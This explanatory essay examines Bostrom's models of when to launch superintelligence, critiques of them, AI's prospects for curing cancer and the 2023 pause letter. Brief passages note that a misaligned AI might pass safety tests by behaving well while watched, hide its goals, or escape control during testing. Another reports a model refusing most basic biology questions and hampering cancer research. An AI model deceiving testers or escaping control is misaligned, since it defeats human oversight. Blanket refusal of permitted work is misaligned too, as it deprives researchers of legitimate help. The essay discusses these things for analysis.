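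The eight-month wait also assumes that AI can give people 1,400 years of life. If it can add only 20 years, the rule allows a launch at a risk of 6.4%, and the wait grows to nearly eleven years. A smaller gain justifies less risk, and most people will still be alive to benefit later.

### Why discounting can push either way

Bostrom calculates these waits by weighting every year of life equally. He then adds pure time preference, which may lengthen or shorten the wait. The table shows the best wait when the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year.

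| Discount rate | Life after AI as good as now | Life after AI twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

In the first column, AI makes life longer but no better, and most of the extra years are centuries away. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years count as only 33 and the 40 years as 18. A successful launch now would therefore give people less than twice what they already have, instead of 35 times as much, so more caution makes sense. The cutoff in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to 44%.

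In the second column, each year of waiting is also a year of living half as well as people could. The more impatient people are, the more they mind postponing that better life, and the sooner they want to launch.

The formula shows both effects. If *ρ* is the discount rate and life after AI is *k* times as good as life now, developers should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*0 + *ρ* − (*m*1 + *ρ*)/*k*) / (*m*0 + *ρ* + *r*)

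When *k* is 1, the two discount rates in the numerator cancel out and only the one in the denominator remains, so a higher rate lowers the acceptable risk. When *k* is 2, half of the discount rate remains in the numerator. This outweighs the effect of the denominator, so a higher rate raises the acceptable risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the effect reverses when life after AI is about 23% better than life now.

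But even the best future can't justify every level of risk. As *k* grows, the acceptable risk rises towards a ceiling of (*m*0 + *ρ*)/(*m*0 + *ρ* + *r*). With a 3% discount rate (*ρ*) and the risk falling by 10% a year (*r*), that ceiling is 34%. If the risk is higher, it is better to wait, because waiting improves people's chance of reaching that future.

Discounting has its largest effect when progress is very slow. If a 50% risk falls by only 0.1% a year, the best choice without discounting is to launch immediately. With a 3% discount rate, and assuming life is no better after launch, the best choice is to wait 142 years, by which time nearly everyone now alive would be dead.

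### Staking a life on a coin toss

So far, a life of 1,400 years has counted as 35 times as good as one of 40. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, so most seem to value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom allows for this with a formula in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics.

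The change makes the best wait somewhat longer. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after AI, it rises from 6.7 years to 8.4 if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait rises from zero to about a year. Developers would still launch at a risk of 21% in the first case and 18% in the second.

This is a mild form of caution. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss for a doubled life, but accept it for a life just over two and a half times as long. A person with 40 years left would accept an even chance of dying immediately or living another 102 years. Some people would take that bet, but many parents of young children surely would not.

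### Pausing once the AI exists

Because nobody can deploy a general AI today, a more elaborate version of the model separates the years before the AI exists from any pause between building and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build the AI, because they can then study the real system and use its abilities in their research. He assumes that the risk falls by 70% a year for about the first three and a half months, then by 25% a year for a year, by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

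On these figures, the first 16 months of a pause remove almost half of the risk and later months remove much less, so the best pause is often about 16 months or shorter. Suppose the AI is five years away, the risk falls by 5% a year until then, and life is twice as good after deployment. With the same mild risk aversion and a 3% discount rate, the best pause is nine months if the risk today is 20%, 16 months if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%.

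If developers could also build the AI sooner, then in the model, hurrying is better. With a 20% risk today, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 16 months before launch, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 10.5%. Taking the full five years and pausing for nine months would reduce the risk to 9.4%, but delay the launch by four and a half years.

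The case for hurrying relies on a burst of progress at the start of the pause, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has yet observed. His model also leaves out the risk of catastrophe before deployment. An AI dangerous enough to need a pause might escape its developers' control during testing, and if they had rushed to build it, they would have had less time to learn how to contain it.

#### What safety tests add

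In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and developers run a test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk. The system's chance of failing each test equals its remaining risk. A system with a 90% risk will therefore fail most of its tests, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

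Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause before launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it cuts the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 because developers launch early when the system keeps passing tests, and the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom concludes that developers should use test results to decide when to launch, rather than fix a date in advance.

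This advice is sensible if the tests are reliable, but a misaligned AI might pass them by behaving well while developers are watching. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence could hide its goals and its intelligence, and points to growing evidence that current systems are starting to understand their own situation. In Bostrom's model, the most dangerous systems are the most likely to fail the tests. If they are also the best at cheating, a series of passes is much weaker evidence of safety.

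#### Medicine without superintelligence

Waiting would do less harm if other medical research lengthened lives first. Suppose mortality dropped to the level of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as a general AI existed, without anyone deploying it. If that happened today, the best pause for a 50% risk would rise from 16 months to about six years at a 3% discount rate, and to 15 years at 1.5%. If mortality doubled instead, perhaps because weaker AI systems had helped someone make a biological weapon, the best pause would generally be shorter.

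Bostrom also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where one reader objected that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is. Bostrom had replied to a similar point that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late rather than early. The reader still has a point, because the main results treat superintelligence as the only way to live much longer. They would favour more caution if people had even a fair chance of another way to do so.

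#### Pauses that go wrong

The pause that is optimal in a model may be impossible to arrange in practice. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Hardware might keep improving in the meantime, causing AI to advance explosively when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

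Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, because it ends by itself when competitors catch up. Such a pause would probably be short, since he puts the current lead at only a few months. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but he thinks both are more likely to outlast their purpose. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

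### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person because people face different risks of dying. Under the rule without discounting, if the danger from AI falls by 10% a year, a sick person with a 10% chance of dying each year is best off accepting any AI risk below 48%. A healthy young adult can wait until the AI is far safer. Someone whose life is miserable also has less to lose and more to gain than someone who is comfortable.

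Many philosophers and economists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to hurry. He points out that although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because they die younger.

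It is less obvious whether an old person is badly off. Bostrom compares four answers:

- If people with few years left are worse off, the old deserve priority and the launch should come sooner.
- If people who have lived for fewer years so far are worse off, the young deserve priority. Bostrom rejects this with the example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get the only dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the younger has a stronger claim.
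- If people with shorter total lives are worse off, priority in rich countries goes mostly to older people, since the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. In poor countries the answer is unclear.
- If a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little, the old have little to gain from AI and the young have a lot to lose. The launch should then come much later.

Bostrom thinks the last answer confuses age with illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients valued their time even in poor health, which is good evidence against the idea that life after 70 is worth little. It doesn't show that they would accept a large risk to their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

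The argument also assumes that the worst off would receive the treatment. Several readers doubted this, and one suggested that only billionaires might get it. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and almost no risk would be acceptable under the model. The result is more troubling if one person in ten received the treatment. The average after a successful launch would then be 176 years, and the cutoff would be 77%, so nine people in ten could face a 77% risk of death with nothing to gain even if the launch succeeded. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off would have to reject that gamble, even though it is no worse than never launching by the model's measure.

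### Too many deaths in the model

The 2.5% mortality hazard strongly affects the waiting times, and it is about three times too high. It would mean 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population.

Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left have a one-in-40 chance of dying every year, whatever their age. But most people die old, so a 35-year-old, who may have about 40 years left, is very unlikely to die next year. Assuming a constant risk gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts far too many deaths in the next few years, when developers have to decide whether to wait.

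If the initial risk is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile under Bostrom's hazard only if research lowers the risk by at least about 1.9 percentage points. With the real death rate, about 0.5 points is enough. The table shows the best wait recalculated with a hazard of 0.76%, without discounting and with everything else unchanged.

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Wait at Bostrom's hazard | Wait at today's death rate |
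|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 25 years |
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |

The last column slightly overstates the waits because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The rule still holds when their death rate changes, since it depends only on the rate at launch. If the death rate rises to 0.9% over the next decade, the wait in the third row is just under ten years, which is still about 14 times as long as Bostrom's eight months.

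The correction matters less if AI also makes life much better. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the correction changes the best choice for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year from launching at once to waiting about two and a half years. Waiting then also means that people go without the better life for longer, and the lower death rate doesn't reduce that loss. The correction doesn't change the 97% cutoff either, because that figure uses only average life expectancy.

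Readers who discussed the paper on LessWrong seem to have missed this problem, although one rebuilt the model and found a misprint in the waiting times. The problem affects Bostrom's conclusion more than most of the philosophical objections do, because it remains even if one accepts his values. If the main benefit of AI is longer life, someone who cares only about people now alive and accepts his hopes for medicine still has good reason to wait much longer than he suggests.

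### Future people, and the wishes of living ones

Most of the paper's critics objected to its values. Bostrom's 2003 paper treated the loss of future generations as the main reason for caution, but his 2026 models give that loss no weight. One commenter on Bostrom's post compared this to the outlook of someone who would kill anyone in their way to avoid dying, and argued that any earlier generation that reasoned like this would have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. The first model does imply this, because a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 years that people would be giving up.

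Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view as a complete morality, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view and that studying the parts separately is useful. He also argued that voters and governments care mostly about their living fellow citizens, so the assumption is closer to real politics than concern for people in the distant future. This is a fair defence of studying the question, but he often drops the qualification in the paper, for instance when he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is so only if future people do not count.

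Binder's 2021 model shows how much the qualification matters. As Bostrom describes it, Binder compares the danger of launching a superintelligence with the danger that something else destroys humanity first. The second danger depends on humanity's yearly chance of extinction, which is far lower than a person's yearly chance of dying. If that chance is 0.1%, the figure in the Stern Review, and a successful AI would remove it, then the acceptable risk from AI is about 1% when that risk falls by a tenth of its value each year. A 20% risk would take 29 years to fall that far.

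Someone can also reject the paper's conclusion without giving possible people any claim of their own. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that living people want things that a count of their healthy years leaves out, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. But as Haggstrom notes, this answer covers only relatives who are already alive. Bostrom accepted that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis, which he has not done.

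It is hard to know how strong that wish is. One commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people do not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. This suggests that most people are not longtermists, but they may still care somewhat about humanity's future, and even modest concern changes the answer.

The reader who rebuilt the model tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to eleven years, and remaining life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. At the real death rate, people would have to give up nothing, because eleven years is then about the best wait for them too.

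### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

The same reader built an argument on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies then scores the same as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the plan monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have children. The reader concluded that the gamble must be at least as bad as the plan.

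Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. His first model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to that level, and the later models include more considerations. He also argued that killing people in a lottery may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Everyone would share the same fate if the AI were launched, whereas in the lottery a few people would benefit from the deaths of the rest.

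Inequality is a real difference between the two cases. The distinction between killing people and allowing technology to advance helps him less, because a company that deploys a system it expects to kill everyone is doing more than standing by. The later models also still allow very large risks. Under the launch rule, an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year justifies a launch when it reaches 32%. Few people would let a company kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, and a model that treats that choice as equal to the launch leaves out something most people think matters.

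In the models, death is also the worst possible result. Some readers feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else permanently, or that people might survive in conditions worse than death. Bostrom says that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than his cutoffs, perhaps as high as 100%. This follows only if the survivors' lives are worth living. His formulas give every year of life a positive value, so they can't represent a future worse than death.

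### Whose operation is it?

Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient, and calls the omission "shockingly elitist". Haggstrom grants that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build a superintelligence. Haggstrom expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would find it absurd to be asked. Even if people do not understand their own interests, Haggstrom considers it unacceptable to impose a 95% risk of death on them for their own good.

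Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions. Haggstrom fears that policymakers and the heads of AI companies will remember only the bold claim.

Kulveit made both complaints on LessWrong, where Bostrom replied. Bostrom agreed that people may well quote the paper in this careless way, and said he has no talent for staying on message. On consent, he replied that advisers can help a patient by working out the risks, even though the patient makes the final decision. The same analysis, he said, could inform whoever decides about AI. He expects the process to be neither ideal nor fully legitimate in any case, so he thinks the practical question is how different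 groups might nudge it. He may be right about how companies and governments will behave, but this doesn't answer Haggstrom's question of who is entitled to accept the risk on everyone's behalf.

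## Whether AI would save lives soon: the case of cancer

Bostrom's waiting times depend on medicine that nobody has developed yet. The example people give most often is a cure for cancer, which kills almost ten million people a year. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, explains that this promise is so powerful because, if AI really can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die. People who want faster AI development speak of an "invisible graveyard" of patients whom quicker progress would have saved. The number of such patients depends on how soon AI would produce treatments and on whether anything else could produce them.

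### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He estimates that an AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would achieve 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in biology in its first five to ten years. As McCarty summarises it in *Levers for Biological Progress*, doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and most cancers would disappear. Emma Pierson, an AI researcher whom Amodei once mentored, reports his figure for cancer as a possible 95% fall in deaths in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026).

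Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks far more talent could produce such discoveries ten times as fast. The same few scientists tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Many of these discoveries are also independent of one another, so AI systems could work on a large number at once.

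He admits that cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months and human studies take years. Good data are also scarce, and the body is so complex that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one change. For these reasons he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one, and he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year. He thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The first Covid vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. If most AI-designed drugs worked that well and took about a year each, his forecast would be feasible.

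The argument is stronger for discoveries than for cures. His own example of a breakthrough is CRISPR. The first treatment to use it reached the market in late 2023, 11 years after scientists showed how to cut DNA with it. Ten times as many research tools would surely help patients eventually, but perhaps not within the decade.

Amodei has not pushed back his forecast. Huffington (2026), in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, quotes a recent post in which he says he thinks it possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. His most aggressive timeline in 2024 was seven to twelve years, so both forecasts are for some time between 2031 and 2036. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said much the same about curing all disease.

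Many people who work on disease disagree. The cardiologist Eric Topol told a reporter that there is no precedent for new drugs changing everything in five or ten years. Catherine Young of Harvard's school of public health points out that cancer is more than 200 diseases with different causes. In November 2026, after a year of record investment, a trade editor was still "highly doubtful" that AI would cure most diseases within ten years (Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*). Huffington herself objects that the way people live causes an estimated 80% of chronic disease and early death. That is a good argument for prevention, but drugs can also treat diseases caused by the way people live.

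### What AI-designed drugs have achieved

Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Companies have used AI in drug development long enough to have some results, though few of their drugs have reached human trials. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The table gives some prominent examples.

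| Drug | Disease | Stage in November 2026 | Results | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo | Decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 3 trial | In 71 patients over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose 98 mL on the top dose and fell 20 mL on placebo | Results in October 2029 |
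| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Phase 3 trials | None yet from these trials | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Stopped | Did not get past an early trial | None |

Zasocitinib has done best, but it is the most doubtful example of AI discovery. Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physics simulations and chose a protein that scientists already knew was a target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib is a clearer case because AI suggested both the target and the molecule, but the trial behind those figures was small and short.

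Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, it announced that it had raised $5 billion. It reported good laboratory results for its cancer drugs but had not yet tested any of them in people. It hopes to begin human trials by the end of 2026, a year later than it first planned, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

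Most drugs fail in human trials. In phase 1, researchers test a drug's safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs go on to phase 2. There, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works, and about 33% of the drugs tested go on to phase 3. In that phase, researchers compare the drug with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25% to 30% of drugs pass. Multiplied together, these rates mean that 6% to 7% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the regulator.

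Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last into later phases. If it doesn't, it would matter little, because even if every AI drug passed phase 1, only 8% to 10% would get through the later phases. AI would have to get much better at predicting which drugs work in people, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks today's systems cannot do this. In *F Cancer*, he writes that researchers keep using AI to find drugs that work in animals but are not safe enough in humans, because nobody understands the biology well enough. He concludes that beating cancer will take deeper forms of AI as well as changes to how companies develop and test drugs.

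### Finding cancers earlier

The evidence is better for screening. In MASAI, a trial in Sweden's public breast-screening programme, researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it, which is the usual practice.

In an early analysis of 80,033 women, doctors found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that chance could just about explain, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, or about one extra cancer found for every 700 women. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. With AI, the radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

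Early detection can matter a great deal. Demsas (2026) notes in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that in the United States nearly all women whose breast cancer has not spread are alive five years after diagnosis, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has reached other organs. But these survival rates exaggerate the benefit of early detection, because someone who learns of a cancer sooner lives longer after the diagnosis even if treatment makes no difference.

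A better test is how many cancers appear between screenings, after a woman has had an all-clear. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed this comparison to show that AI was no worse. The most important measure is how many women die, which no trial has reported yet. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published from 2015 to 2025, adds that only one randomised trial has shown higher detection, in one country and with one AI system.

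The saving in labour is less uncertain and may be the larger benefit. Germany's programme also needs two radiologists for each mammogram and does not have enough of them, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. But software can't help people who never attend, and in 2021 about a quarter of American adults had missed recommended screening for breast, cervical or bowel cancer.

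### From a cure to a patient

According to OpenAI, clinical trials take nearly seven and a half years on average. If Isomorphic Labs gave a cancer drug to its first patient at the end of 2026, trials of average length would end in mid-2034. That is within Amodei's window, but at the usual success rate about 14 of every 15 such drugs would have failed by then. Even zasocitinib, which has been developed fairly quickly, will have taken about seven years from the discovery of the molecule to the FDA's decision.

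Amodei's Covid example probably does not carry over to cancer. Infections were so common in 2020 that a vaccine trial could show a clear result in months, whereas researchers running a cancer trial have to wait to see who survives. Epidemiologists often treat a cancer as cured only if patients who have survived for five years are then no more likely to die than anyone else. By that standard, confirming a cure takes at least five years, although regulators can approve a promising cancer drug much sooner. In a debate with Demsas, the journalist Kelsey Piper cited this delay as a reason to doubt that AI will cure cancer soon. She argued that language models are best at tasks where they can check their answers, which they cannot do for many tasks in cancer research.

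Amodei also thinks that medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them, but the record on hepatitis C suggests that they don't. Modern antiviral pills cure 95% of patients who take them, yet Demsas cites figures showing that two thirds of patients do not get proper treatment. On a much larger scale, children still die of infections that cheap vaccines could have prevented.

### Which benefits need a general AI?

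The software that reads mammograms does only that, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. People can use both safely without solving the alignment problem. The same is broadly true of specialised drug-design programs, though the line between these and more general AI is becoming less clear, since Isomorphic Labs now combines its models with AI agents that reason about biology.

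General-purpose models already help too. Pierson's doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data. Now they describe the analysis in plain English and an AI does it. The drug company Novo Nordisk has used Anthropic's Claude to reduce the paperwork for clinical trials. Delaying more powerful systems would not take these tools away, and Pierson thinks researchers are not yet making full use of them.

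The physician Emilia Javorsky suggests asking of any hard problem whether a lack of intelligence is what blocks it and, if so, whether current AI could help. She finds that today's AI already fills real gaps in cancer drug development, but in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she names the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives as larger obstacles. Her employer campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI and Amodei's company profits from building it, so neither Javorsky nor Amodei is a neutral judge. But the trial record fits her account fairly well, because drugs mostly fail when tested in people, and researchers can't learn how the body will respond without those tests.

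Amodei agrees that a tool for analysing data would achieve little if the data are bad, but he is describing a "virtual biologist" that chooses and runs experiments, invents new methods and tells people or laboratory robots what to do. Such a system could produce the missing data. If he is right, most of the progress he predicts would have to come from AI that directs laboratories rather than from narrow tools, and the goals of such an AI matter a great deal.

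Safety problems can also hold up medicine. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked most basic questions about biology because it feared people might use the model to develop biological weapons. According to Pierson, this made the model far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Within days the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely for a time. Better safeguards would have let cancer researchers use it sooner, so some of the time developers spend on safety does not delay progress for patients.

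### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose a general AI would eventually prevent all ten million cancer deaths a year. The table shows how many more people would die of cancer if developers launched it a year later. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that a ten-year wait replaces the first row's assumption of instant cures. The last column gives the reduction in extinction risk that would save as many lives in expectation, given a population of 8.2 billion.

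| Assumption | Extra deaths in the first ten years | Extra deaths in total | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures reach everyone at once | 10 million | 10 million | 0.12 points |
| Cures take ten years to reach patients | None | 10 million | 0.12 points |
| Narrow tools would supply half of the cures anyway | None | 5 million | 0.06 points |
| Only a third of patients get treatment | None | 1.7 million | 0.02 points |

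A ten-year wait for treatment moves the ten million deaths from the first year to the eleventh without reducing the total. The total would fall only if something else happened in those ten years, such as narrow AI tools or ordinary research finding some of the same cures. That seems likely, though nobody knows whether they would find half of them. Delaying AI would also cause fewer deaths if laboratories and hospitals were already testing as many drugs as they could, since an earlier AI would then only add to the drugs waiting to be tested.

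How long AI takes to produce cancer treatments affects who benefits from an early launch. At the current rate, about 100 million people will die of cancer in the next ten years. If treatments take that long, an early launch exposes these people to the risk of a catastrophe without curing any of them. In that case the sick have the least reason to hurry, contrary to Bostrom's argument that they have the most.

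AI might also prevent deaths from heart disease and other causes, so these figures don't include all the deaths that delay might allow. If AI ended all deaths immediately, the required cut in risk would be 0.77 points, as in the simple count. Judging by the record so far, the figure for the first decade is probably much lower.

### A patient who would rather wait

Pierson writes that she is "rooting for delays" in the arrival of superhuman AI, though she has more reason than most people to want a cure for cancer. She is 35 and carries a mutation that gives her a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. A few weeks before Pierson's essay appeared, surgeons removed her ovaries to protect her from ovarian cancer.

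One of her reasons is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon enough to bet her life on it. AI is strongest in fields like chess, where it can generate endless data and experiment freely. But cancer data come from slow trials, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. Most of the AI experts in a survey she advised on also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

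Her other reason is that a system able to cure cancer would change much else. She says she would cheer for more powerful AI if a cure were the only result. She points to the confusion over Fable 5 as evidence that institutions are not ready. AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) reports that she would accept a longer wait for medical advances if it gave society time to deal with the effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance and war.

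The two reasons are in slight tension. If AI is unlikely to cure her in time, she gives up very little by waiting, so her preference is weak evidence of what patients would sacrifice for safety. The claim that she would wait longer even for real medical gains is more demanding.

The natural objection is that delay adds to the "invisible graveyard" of people who die waiting for treatments. Pierson can accept that risk for herself but not for other patients, some of whom have fewer options. Surgery and regular screening lower her risk, while someone whose cancer has already spread may have only an experimental drug left. That patient could reasonably want AI to develop faster. But a dying patient can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else either. Pierson's essay counts against the assumption that people who fear cancer must want faster AI development, though it does not settle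 how fast that development should be.

### Would the same people die anyway?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that there is a trade-off. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online companion to their book, they grant that delay would normally lead to more deaths, but say that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". They do not want humanity to give up superintelligence forever, and they call the choice between now and never a false one. They also point out that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want their families to face this danger for a possible cure.

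Yudkowsky and Soares's reply depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If it is almost certain, as they believe, an early launch saves nobody. If the risk is 10%, a patient who would otherwise die within a few years has a 90% chance of surviving the launch, and may well want to take that chance if a cure would follow quickly. If the cure would take ten years, the patient dies either way, so they are right about that patient even when the risk is low.

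Yudkowsky and Soares add that the sick have better options. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines are advancing without superintelligence, and narrow AI can speed up the research. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, so that later medicine can revive them. This suggestion is at least as speculative as the cures they warn against counting on, since no one has ever revived a person from a preserved brain. They think, however, that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely do so if the brain had been preserved properly.

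Supporters of an early launch can answer that narrow tools might cure cancer without ever ending ageing. Removing cancer's 18% share of the risk of dying would add only a little over two years to the average life, because that risk climbs so steeply with age that most people who escaped cancer would soon die of something else. The enormous gains in Bostrom's models, and the smaller ones in Jones's, require a treatment for ageing. If only a general AI could find one, a delay would lead to the deaths of people whom no cancer vaccine could save for long.

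This is the strongest medical argument for a general system, but it shifts the case from cancer, where there are at least some trial results, to ageing, where there are almost none. The wait may also be longer. Amodei notes that drugs against ageing are especially slow to test because ageing takes decades, and he hopes that AI will build models accurate enough to speed up testing. Without such models, researchers might need decades to show that a drug stops people ageing, and many people who are old today would die before then.

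## The 2023 call for an AI pause and its critics

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in part of AI development. Critics objected on behalf of people alive today. Some argued that slowing AI would let people die whom AI could have saved, while others argued that talk of dangerous future systems drew attention away from people AI was already harming.

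### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading company agreed to the pause.

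The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, and perhaps one day replace humanity. They also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". None of these concerns depended on counting, as Bostrom had in 2003, the people who might live in the far future.

The proposed pause of "at least" six months could last for years if developers had to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that would rule out most of the launches in Bostrom's later models. But the proposal covered very few systems. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using products already on the market.

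### Is delay a form of murder?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, made an extreme version of the claim that delaying AI kills people. He wrote that AI could fix many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen did not mention the open letter, published seven months earlier, but Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) interpreted his argument as condemning any pause.

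The charge does not fit the 2023 proposal well. The proposed pause covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so developers could have kept improving software that drives cars or reads mammograms. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Even if a six-month pause had delayed the end of all deaths by six months, it would have led to about 31 million deaths, the same expected toll as a 0.38-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction.

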